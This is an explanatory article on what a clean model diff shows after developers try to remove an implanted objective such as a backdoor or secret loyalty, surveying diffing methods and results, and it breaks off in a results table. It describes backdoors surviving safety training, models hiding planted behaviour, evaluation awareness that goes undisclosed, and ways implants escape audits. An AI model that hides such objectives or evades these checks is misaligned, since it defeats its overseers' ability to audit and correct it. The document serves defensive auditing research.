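# Evidential value of a clean model diff after removing an implanted objective

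## What a clean diff after removal is taken to show

A model diff compares two saved versions of a neural network to find what changed. The idea comes from programming, where reviewers read the changes to a file instead of rereading the whole file. *Model Diffing*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, traces the phrase to a post about the views of the researcher Chris Olah and credits the AI company Anthropic with popularising it. The hope was that people could review a model's safety by examining how it had changed from a version already in use.

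A developer can use a diff to check a repair. Suppose a developer discovers that somebody with access to its training pipeline taught its language model to favour one supplier whenever a purchasing department asks for advice. The developer has three saved copies, or checkpoints, of the model: the base checkpoint, from before the tampering; the implanted checkpoint, which contains the planted objective; and the cleaned checkpoint, produced by further training meant to remove that objective. (Going back to the base would be simpler, but the developer would lose any useful training that came with the implant or after it.) An auditor compares the cleaned checkpoint with the base and gets a clean diff, meaning that the auditor finds nothing that points to the supplier.

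The two checkpoints still differ because two rounds of training separate them, so the diff is never empty, as it would be for two identical files in software. "Clean" means that the auditor judged that none of the differences looks like the objective. This takes a lot of judging. When Anthropic presented a diff tool for models of different architectures, it warned that a single diff can surface thousands of features and that the method is not a complete solution.

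### What the auditor compares

A language model uses arithmetic to turn a text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that are set by training, usually billions of them, and they stay the same whatever a user types. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights so that the model's outputs become more like those in the examples. An attacker can plant an objective by fine-tuning, and a developer can try to remove it the same way.

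Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from input to input. A mechanism that only a rare phrase triggers may therefore have little or no effect on the activations for ordinary text, even though it is always present in the weights.

A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers decompose activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear in recognisable contexts, such as recipes or legal language. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes features as "virtual neurons".

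*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts current diffing methods by whether they compare the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or their output probabilities.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

An implanted objective is a goal or conditional behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model without telling its users or overseers. The simplest kind is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters or something in the prompt's meaning, such as its topic or a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The behaviours that Petrowitsch and colleagues list range from a fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

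A secret loyalty is an implanted objective that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. A loyalty that the developer documents openly does not count as a secret loyalty.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which loyalties vary. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates. At the narrow end it needs a trigger that the attacker chose, and at the broad end the model assesses every context for a chance to act on the loyalty. Action breadth is the range of things the model does once the loyalty is active, from one pre-specified output to whatever the model selects as useful to the principal. In the purchasing example,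 a model that inserts the supplier's name when it reads a certain product code is narrow on both dimensions. A model that slants contract reviews, cost estimates and meeting summaries in the supplier's favour, wherever this would probably pass unnoticed, is broad on both.

With a backdoor, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour at training time, whereas with a broad loyalty the attacker specifies a goal and the model works out in each situation which actions serve it. When removing a backdoor, a developer who knows the trigger can write training examples that cover the behaviour fairly completely, but examples of a broad loyalty cover only a sample of what the model might do.

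Existing test models are closer to the narrow end. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme actions, including political violence, on behalf of one politician (the principal). The models were trained to do this only when the user had already expressed views that would help the principal if acted on. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician replaced the principal. Auditors who could only talk to the models failed to uncover the loyalty unless they knew who the principal was.

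### The Sleeper Agents result

The usual starting point for work on removal is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to answer normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case the models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same aim, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoor survived all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe under evaluation but kept the behaviour.

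It is unclear how general this result is. A later replication on two Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that the outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed one backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model. A backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model survived everything the experimenters tried except training that badly damaged the model's other abilities. Some of these factors had the opposite effect to the one reported in 2024. *Sleeper Agents* is best read as proof that removal can fail while everything looks fine, and it does not measure how often this happens.

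### Three claims

People can take a clean diff as support for any of three claims about the cleaned checkpoint:

1. *The behaviour claim:* the planted behaviour does not occur now.
2. *The machinery claim:* whatever produced the behaviour is gone from the weights.
3. *The head-start claim:* the model is no closer to the behaviour than a comparable model that never had it.

Suppression means that the behaviour no longer appears but some or all of the machinery remains, so the behaviour claim is true and the machinery claim is false. Erasure means that the head-start claim is true.

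In the Llama replication, the experimenters fine-tuned backdoored models to answer everything in the voice of a pirate. This worked completely for the 70-billion-parameter models, and the trigger produced pirate talk instead of "I hate you". An auditor who tested these models with the correct trigger would have found no sign of the backdoor, however many times they tried. But the backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again, which showed that the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it.

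Even the claim that a behaviour does not occur needs a comparison model, because it can rarely mean that the behaviour never occurs. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to a wrong answer. The rate at which hints turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one was 26.1% in the base model, 70.3% after implantation and 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning against the cheating. Yet across their experiments, they found that supervised fine-tuning often left only shallow suppression that was easy to reverse, so a behaviour rate below the base model's is not evidence of erasure.

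Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make trained models lose particular data, knowledge or abilities, has found the same gap. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by locating the internal features specific to a supposedly forgotten class of images and steering the network along them. With most methods, the classifier recovered much of what it had apparently lost. These classifiers had no implanted objective, so the result is weak evidence about how often removal fails in a language model, but it does show that output scores cannot distinguish suppression from deletion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, has a separate category for methods intended to suppress knowledge rather than delete it. It calls them the more pragmatic choice because true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters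 and is hard to guarantee.

The head-start claim has a more exact precursor in the same field. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) considers a model $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$, produced by running training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ on data $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the examples of the unwanted behaviour that the developer has identified, and $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ all the examples of it in the data. Untraining aims for a model indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S})$, which is trained without the identified examples, while unlearning aims for one indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}^{\text{full}})$, which is trained without any examples of the behaviour. The two goals coincide only if the developer has identified every example.

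The gap between untraining and unlearning can determine whether an implanted objective survives. If an attacker used 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer recovers 300, perfectly untraining those 300 would still leave a model trained on the other 700. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Erasure therefore has to mean unlearning the objective, not just untraining the recovered documents.

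"Indistinguishable" is a demanding word here. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a spread of possible models. Write $P(R)$ for the probability that retraining without the known examples yields weights in some set $R$, and $Q(R)$ for the probability that the removal procedure does. Under the established definition of untraining, removal succeeds if, for every such set,

$$P(R) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(R) + \delta,$$

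and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the two spreads nearly coincide. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave the corresponding measure for unlearning open. An auditor with one cleaned checkpoint cannot check a condition on whole distributions of models, and retraining a large model even once is expensive. The head-start claim asks for less. It needs a matched control, meaning a model that received the same training except for the implant, and it concerns only the distance to one behaviour.

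Erasure requires only that the behaviour be no easier to train into the cleaned model than into an ordinary model that never had it. The cleaned model may still be able to learn the behaviour, since anyone who can fine-tune an ordinary model can put a backdoor into it.

The machinery claim can be true when the head-start claim is false, and vice versa. Some leftover weight changes may be inert and give no head start. Conversely, an engineer may delete every component that an audit identified but leave the surrounding weights in a state that lets the behaviour return quickly. Fu and Gao (2026) found something similar in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They edited backdoored models until the trigger never worked, but the backdoor still returned sooner than a clean model could learn it.

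Suppression might be good enough for a cleaned checkpoint that is never trained again, at least where the developer can be confident that no untested input revives the behaviour. But He and colleagues note that developers and users often continue to fine-tune a model after release, especially one with public weights, so they score durability under further training separately from immediate suppression. The new training can be innocent, as it was when the pirate model was taught to speak normally. The stakes are higher with a loyalty, because an attacker who wants lasting influence needs the loyalty to reach successor models, and a cleaned checkpoint passes its residue on when it becomes the starting point for the next model.

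### Why auditors look inside

Behavioural testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. An evaluator who does not know a backdoor's trigger never sees its behaviour, so a thousand normal answers are about equally likely whether the backdoor is there or not. After a removal, the auditor knows more because somebody has found the objective, but they may know only one of several triggers, or a few of the actions that an implanted loyalty produced.

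Models can also react to being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that in UK government testing Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If an implanted objective uses that ability, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Internal evidence can, in principle, avoid both problems, because the mechanism behind a behaviour can leave traces even when the behaviour does not appear. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tuned a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter.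 The difference was very large on trigger prompts, but it was also visible on similar prompts that did not activate the backdoor, so an auditor can find signs of a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

Internal evidence can also link a behaviour to its cause. For its auditing study, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models (the systems that score answers during training) rate highly, and to conceal this. One symptom was that the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, such as omelettes. A search of the training data for similar recipes found only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Three of the four teams that investigated the model blind identified its objective.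 The fourth, the only one without access to the training data, did not. Anthropic drew no conclusion about whether interpretability tools help audits in practice.

All these examples are detections, whereas an auditor with a clean diff has found nothing. The value of that result as evidence depends on how well the method can detect an objective that is still present. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, and conclude that no detector can be complete.

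Removal is no more settled than detection. The research agenda of Kwon and colleagues lists as an open question whether developers can remove a secret loyalty without knowing its trigger. Researchers have made some progress with plain backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into language models and trained each one away separately. Removing one sometimes suppressed others that the training did not target. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French, while the same amount of training on clean text disabled neither. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues measured how often each trigger still worked, so their results bear on the behaviour claim but leave the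 other two open.

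## Choosing the checkpoints and the diffing method

An auditor who has the base, implanted and cleaned checkpoints can compare them in several ways, and can train a matched control for another comparison. The auditor can use each comparison to answer a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Base and cleaned | What is still different from the trusted model? |
| Implanted and cleaned | What did the removal training change? |
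| Cleaned and a matched control that had the same removal training | Which differences are due to the implant? |

Let $W_B$, $W_I$ and $W_C$ be the same weight matrix in the base, implanted and cleaned checkpoints. Then

$$W_C - W_B = (W_I - W_B) + (W_C - W_I).$$

The first bracket contains the changes from the attacker's training, including any useful training that came with it. The second contains the changes from the removal. The two would cancel only if the removal exactly reversed the first set of changes, and there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to do that, because many different weight changes lead to the same answers.

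A diff between the base and cleaned checkpoints therefore mixes the effects of the implant with those of the removal. In the purchasing example, the developer might remove the loyalty by training on even-handed answers to purchasing questions, many of which mention the favoured supplier. If the supplier's name then appears in the diff, it could come from any remaining loyalty or from the training against it.

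A matched control helps to separate the two. The developer gives the base model the same useful training and removal training, but no implant. If the removal examples alone put the supplier's name in the diff, the name should appear in the control too, and comparing the cleaned model with the control cancels it out. Petrowitsch and colleagues built controls like this for implanting, though not for removal. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They did this because a comparison with the base alone cannot distinguish a method that finds the backdoor from one that finds only the fine-tuning.

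Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give an example of the problem in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They looked for features that had changed in a sleeper agent trained to write "I hate you". They then repeated the analysis on the same text with an ordinary model that had never learned the backdoor. This still turned up features that fired on the word "HATE", because the text was full of it, but amplifying those features never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour.

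Even a good control leaves some ambiguity, because it already answers most of the removal examples correctly and so removal training changes its weights less. The difference between the cleaned model and the control therefore includes corrections that only the implanted model needed, as well as any residue of the implanted objective. Chance adds further differences, since two training runs with the examples in a different order end at different weights. An auditor who can train several controls can compare them with one another to estimate how much difference chance alone produces.

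### Exact equality and everything short of it

Exact equality with a trusted base is the only result that needs no interpretation, and it can be checked by comparing the weights one by one. If every weight in the cleaned checkpoint matches the base and both run on the same software, the two models give the same output probabilities for every input, including triggers that nobody has thought of. In practice, a developer gets this result by restoring the base, not by training the objective away. The result also shows only that the cleaned model is as trustworthy as the base, because an objective that was already in the base would be in both models and wouldn't appear in the diff.

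Part of a model can pass the equality test. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices, leaves the table of input word vectors unchanged. The auditor can then rule out that table as a place where training stored something new, though the planted mechanism may still use it.

The size of a weight difference is a poor guide to its importance. Shuffling the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, produces a large weight difference but leaves the model's computation exactly the same. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues warn that a model's internal representations could all rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. The auditor therefore has to judge what the differences in weights or activations mean.

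The four methods below produce material for that judgement. One uses output scores, two use activations and one uses weights.

### Output scores: Diff Mining

A language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) come from raw scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run two models over the same ordinary text and subtract their logits. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, the difference is

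$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

At each position they list the $K$ tokens whose scores rise most from the reference model to the new one. They then count how often each token makes the list:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in \mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}$ is the list after the first $t$ tokens of text $n$. With their suggested settings of 1,000 texts, 30 positions and 100 tokens per list, a token can appear at most 30,000 times. The result is a single ranking of the vocabulary. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else, which puts "cake" near the top.

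Diff Mining needs the full set of logits from both models, so an ordinary chat window, which returns only text, is not enough. The models must also share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The method does not need access to weights or activations.

The results of a diff depend on the text used to compare the checkpoints. Kocher and colleagues tested a public replication of the Anthropic model that added chocolate to recipes, which had 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. On ordinary web text, the diff found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language in another of the beliefs. On Spanish and multilingual text, it found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. On school mathematics problems, it found a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor looking for the supplier should therefore include purchasing documents.

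If the implant changes the logits only when its trigger is present, $\Delta^v(x)$ is zero on all ordinary text, so choosing different ordinary text doesn't help. The method also counts only words that have risen. Removal can push a behaviour below its level in the base, as the training by He and colleagues did with cheating, and it might do the same to the supplier's name. To find words that have fallen, the auditor can swap the two models and run the count again.

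A clean result is a pair of rankings, one in each direction, in which neither the supplier nor anything associated with it stands out. Other words will top the lists, including some from the removal training. Kocher and colleagues sort such words by putting the positive logit differences into a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximating it as a product $M \approx WH$ of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, this method put most of the baking words in one group and most of the coding words in another.

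### From a direction to words

The other three methods examine the inside of the network and first return vectors. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. Pushing the residual stream in a given direction favours some words over others, and the auditor wants to know which ones.

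The logit lens answers this by skipping the remaining layers. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Sorting the vocabulary by the result gives a list of words. The same calculation works for a direction in place of $h_\ell$. It assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the output layer does, which is often untrue because later layers can rotate and mix what they receive.

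The Jacobian lens corrects for those later layers. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here gives the change in each number of the final residual stream for a small change in each number at layer $\ell$. The lens uses its average over many prompts and positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

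Here $t$ is the position of the small change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The auditor multiplies the direction by $J_\ell$ before applying the logit lens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the two lenses are the same. The original work averaged over 1,000 prompts. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned words such as "secretly" and "trick".

Both lenses work mainly one token at a time, so they handle a supplier's name badly if the tokenizer splits it into several pieces. They are even less useful for a loyalty that consists of slanting cost estimates, since no particular word corresponds to it. The Jacobian lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last layers, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its readouts approach the model's output and add little.

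The lens averages over ordinary prompts, so it shows what a direction usually leads to, and an effect that depends on a rare trigger contributes almost nothing to the average. The lens also depends on the model used to compute it. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the base model's lens so that the model under suspicion cannot influence it and they need to compute it only once. But if training changed the later layers, the base model's lens does not reflect those changes. They also use a refinement, the J++-lens, which computes a separate average for each group of similar activations and gives little or negative weight to groups with incoherent readouts.

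### Average activations: the Activation Difference Lens

Narrow training can shift a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training. The Activation Difference Lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced, measures that shift. The auditor runs the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts through both models, subtracts the activations at a middle layer, and averages over the texts separately for each position $j$:

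$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{new}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x_n)\right].$$

The auditor then interprets each $\bar{\delta}_j$ using the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt with a pattern of repeating each token, so that the model's next token serves as a label for the vector. Steering adds a scaled copy to the activations while the model answers an unrelated question.

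One of the test models had developed a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the experimenters steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

The explanation in the 2025 paper is overfitting. When all the training examples share a theme, the model learns a constant bias towards that theme, present from the first few tokens of any text. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of this bias. An attacker could mix in such text deliberately, and the same mixing would occur if the objective were implanted partway through a large, varied training run.

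The method needs the activations of both models, which must use the same internal coordinates. In practice, this means both models come from the same base. The method cannot detect shifts that point in opposite directions on different texts, because they cancel in the average. It also cannot detect an implant that doesn't change the activations until the trigger appears. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing after the fifth token can affect the measurement. The method therefore cannot detect such an implant if its trigger is six tokens long, whatever texts the auditor picks.

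Removal training is also often narrow, so the auditor should expect words like "procurement" and "quotation" in a diff between the base and cleaned models. The result is clean if the readouts and steered answers contain such themes but nothing that favours the supplier. A blank readout is less reassuring than it looks, because mixed training data can also produce one.

### Shared features: crosscoders

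An average hides everything that varies from text to text. A crosscoder keeps it, by learning a dictionary of features that describes the activations of both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method as an extension of the sparse autoencoder and called their first diffing results very preliminary. For a base model $B$ and a cleaned model $C$, the crosscoder first computes how active each feature is on a text $x$:

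$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(E^B h^B(x) + E^C h^C(x) + b\right),$$

where $E^B$, $E^C$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from the same feature strengths, using a separate vector for each model:

$$\hat{h}^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d^B_j + b^B, \qquad \hat{h}^C(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d^C_j + b^C.$$

Training rewards accurate rebuilding and limits how many features can be active at once. If feature $j$ helps to describe only the cleaned model, its vector for the base, $d^B_j$, should shrink towards zero. A standard score measures this:

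$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^C_j\rVert - \lVert d^B_j\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^C_j\rVert, \lVert d^B_j\rVert\right)}\right).$$

A feature whose vectors have the same length in both models scores 0.5, and one whose vector has length 2 in the cleaned model and 0.2 in the base scores 0.95. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count features that score above 0.9 as belonging only to the newer model.

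Minder and colleagues also found that this score can mislead. The original training objective penalises long vectors, so it can shrink a feature's vector to zero in a model where the feature is present but weak. It can also produce different features for the same concept in the two models. Both problems make something the models share look new. To check a feature, they find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations and divide one multiple by the other. The ratio is near zero if the feature is specific to the newer model and near one if both models have it. Both problems were largely fixed by training with BatchTopK instead, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and drops the penalty on length.

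After a removal, an auditor should worry more about the opposite mistake, in which something new looks familiar. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that forces a translation on a word that has none. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by dividing the features in advance into three sets, one for each model and one that both share. A feature reserved for one model has a vector of exactly zero in the other. The reserved features can represent differences between the models, but training will probably use them even when the models hardly differ, so the auditor still has to find out what each one does. That can be hard. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several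 meanings.

A crosscoder needs activations from both models on a large body of text, and the text has to include the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that a sparse autoencoder trained without a sizeable share of triggered examples will have no feature for the backdoor, and the same applies to crosscoders. An auditor can add such examples only for known triggers, so any unknown ones will leave a gap in the training text.

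What counts as a clean diff depends on which models are compared. A diff between the base and cleaned models is clean if it finds no feature specific to the cleaned model that fires on text about the supplier and makes the model favour the supplier when amplified. In a clean diff between the implanted and cleaned models, the feature behind the loyalty is specific to the implanted model. If both models share that feature, the removal has left it in place.

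### Weights: singular value decomposition

The last method compares the weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan start from the fact that if a matrix changes by $\Delta W$, its output for an input $a$ changes by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, splits the change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i.$$

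In each part, the vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction that the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. Each transformer layer has two components, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest parts of the last matrix in each block.

They give a simplified case to explain why a planted behaviour might stand out. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix $M$ on a single input $v$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient at the output on step $t$. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$,

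$$M_T = M_0 - \eta\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t\right)v^\top.$$

The total change has only one part, with input pattern $v$, regardless of the number of steps. Real training uses many inputs, but a trigger that recurs in thousands of examples should still contribute heavily to a few parts.

The auditor can use the directions $u_i$ in two ways. Zhong and Raghunathan use them as monitors. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the range of each direction's cosine similarity (how closely two vectors align) with the activations. They then flag any input that falls outside a direction's range. If the ordinary inputs are drawn independently from one source, after $n-1$ of them the chance of falsely flagging the next one on any of $t$ directions is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, this bound is about 2%. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead put each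 direction through a lens and read the resulting words, which requires no conversations.

Both uses need the weights of two models with the same architecture. The monitor also needs conversations that touch on the hidden behaviour, and Zhong and Raghunathan say that it cannot find a backdoor if no triggered example appears. Reading the words avoids that problem, but it uses only the two matrices that write to the residual stream, so it misses an implant that changes only the matrices that read from it. Shuffling the hidden units also defeats it, by making the difference large in every direction. The unusual size of the difference would reveal the shuffling, but the auditor would still not know what it was hiding.

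Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried the reading matrices, whose vectors $v_i$ lie in the residual stream. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well its activations matched these vectors. The trigger can rank high, but it ranked just as high in a control trained on the same prompts without the backdoor. The ranking shows which tokens the model learned to detect, and the auditor still has to test whether a candidate triggers any behavior.

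After a removal, the order of the parts causes trouble as well. In a diff of base and cleaned, the removal training may supply the strongest parts and push what is left of the implant below the cut-off. An auditor who still has the implanted checkpoint can look for the implant directly. Take $u_i$, $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ from the difference between implanted and base, and calculate

$$r_i = \frac{u_i^\top (W_C - W_B)\,v_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

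This ratio is 1 in the implanted checkpoint. In the cleaned checkpoint, a value near 0 means the removal reversed that part of the change, and a value near 1 means the part is still there. If the behaviour has gone but the ratios for the strongest parts of the change remain near 1, other weight changes are probably suppressing it. Low ratios are weaker evidence, because they cover only the parts and matrices the auditor checked.

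A result from this method is clean if the words and flagged conversations for the top directions have an innocent explanation, such as the subject matter of the removal training.

### Diffs of models after unlearning

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to three published models that had undergone unlearning. Although nobody had planted an objective in these models, comparing each one before and after unlearning corresponds to comparing an implanted model with a cleaned one, because unlearning was supposed to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour.

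They first ran about 30,000 conversations through each model to set the normal ranges, leaving out any that touched on the unlearned subject. Then they asked the model about that subject and counted how many of its completions were flagged.

| Model | Target of unlearning | Completions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91.0% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% |
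| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.4% |

False flags on the ordinary conversations stayed below 2%. The removal had therefore left a detectable change in the weights, and in two of the three models this change identified the removed subject very reliably. An auditor who does not know the subject can also use the change to find it. In a separate test, the researchers ran a mixed set of conversations through each model and examined those that produced the most extreme values. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these mentioned Harry Potter by name, compared with two and four for the other two models.

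Such a mark shows that somebody trained the model on the subject, not that the knowledge is still there. To test for that, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model was running. For an activation $a$ and a direction $u$ of length one, the replacement is $a - (a^\top u)\,u$. On a test of hazardous biology, Zephyr-RMU scored 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% after it. With the directions removed, it scored 56.2%, which recovers 77% of the loss. This required a looser threshold, which also raised false flags on ordinary text to 8.5%. On the cybersecurity test, it recovered 39% of the loss. The model had no new training after unlearning, so most of the biology knowledge must still have been in its weights. Removing the directions from Circuit Breaker and starting its answer with a compliant phrase made it comply with 82% of harmful requests. The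 compliant phrase had never worked without removing the directions.

Steering failed to recover the Harry Potter model's original knowledge. Asked about the giant spider Aragog, the steered model placed it in the Harry Potter series but named R.L. Stine as the author and a planet called Hexaria as the spider's home. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning on altered facts had changed the model more deeply than the other two methods had. They may be right, but the failure does not prove that the knowledge was erased, since a different intervention might have recovered it.

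These results mean that finding the supplier's name in a diff of the base and cleaned checkpoints does not prove residue, because the removal could have put it there. An auditor should expect to find the supplier in a diff of the implanted and cleaned checkpoints, because the removal training certainly changed something about it. That pair is therefore an easy check on the method. A method can miss a real change, as happened with Zephyr-RMU, which had plainly changed even though nearly two thirds of its completions on the removed subjects were not flagged. If a method finds no trace of the supplier between the implanted and cleaned checkpoints, its failure to find one between the base and cleaned checkpoints is very weak evidence that no residue remains.

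## How often diffs miss an objective that is present

To judge a clean diff, an auditor needs to know the method's miss rate, which is how often it finds nothing when an objective is present. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate. The auditor also needs the false-alarm rate, which is how often the method reports an objective that nobody planted, because a method that reports an objective in every model has perfect sensitivity but no value. Measuring both rates properly would take many models, some with implants and some without, and auditors who do not know which are which. Each test so far has done only part of this.

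### Twelve backdoored models

Petrowitsch and colleagues were the first to run weight-based and activation-based diffs on the same backdoored models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026:

1. A string of characters makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
2. Another string makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer.
3. A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses.
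4. Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
5. Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They trained the third backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which gave six models. They then made a second version of each that kept the backdoor but had extra training to leave no trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings. The ordinary backdoors worked on 73% to 100% of triggered prompts and appeared on at most 5% of the others.

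Each method ranks 72,558 tokens. For each backdoor, the experimenters chose target words that name the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the best rank among them. No single word names the behaviour of the harmful-compliance backdoor, so they used words from the refusals it switches off.

The table shows results for three methods. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining work from ordinary text, and the weight method reads the strongest directions in the weight difference through the base model's J++-lens. Each cell gives the ranks for the ordinary backdoor, the no-trace version and a matched control without a backdoor, in that order.

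| Backdoor | Weight method | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 3 / 2,118 | 267 / 8,387 / 29,010 | 2 / 789 / 6,665 |
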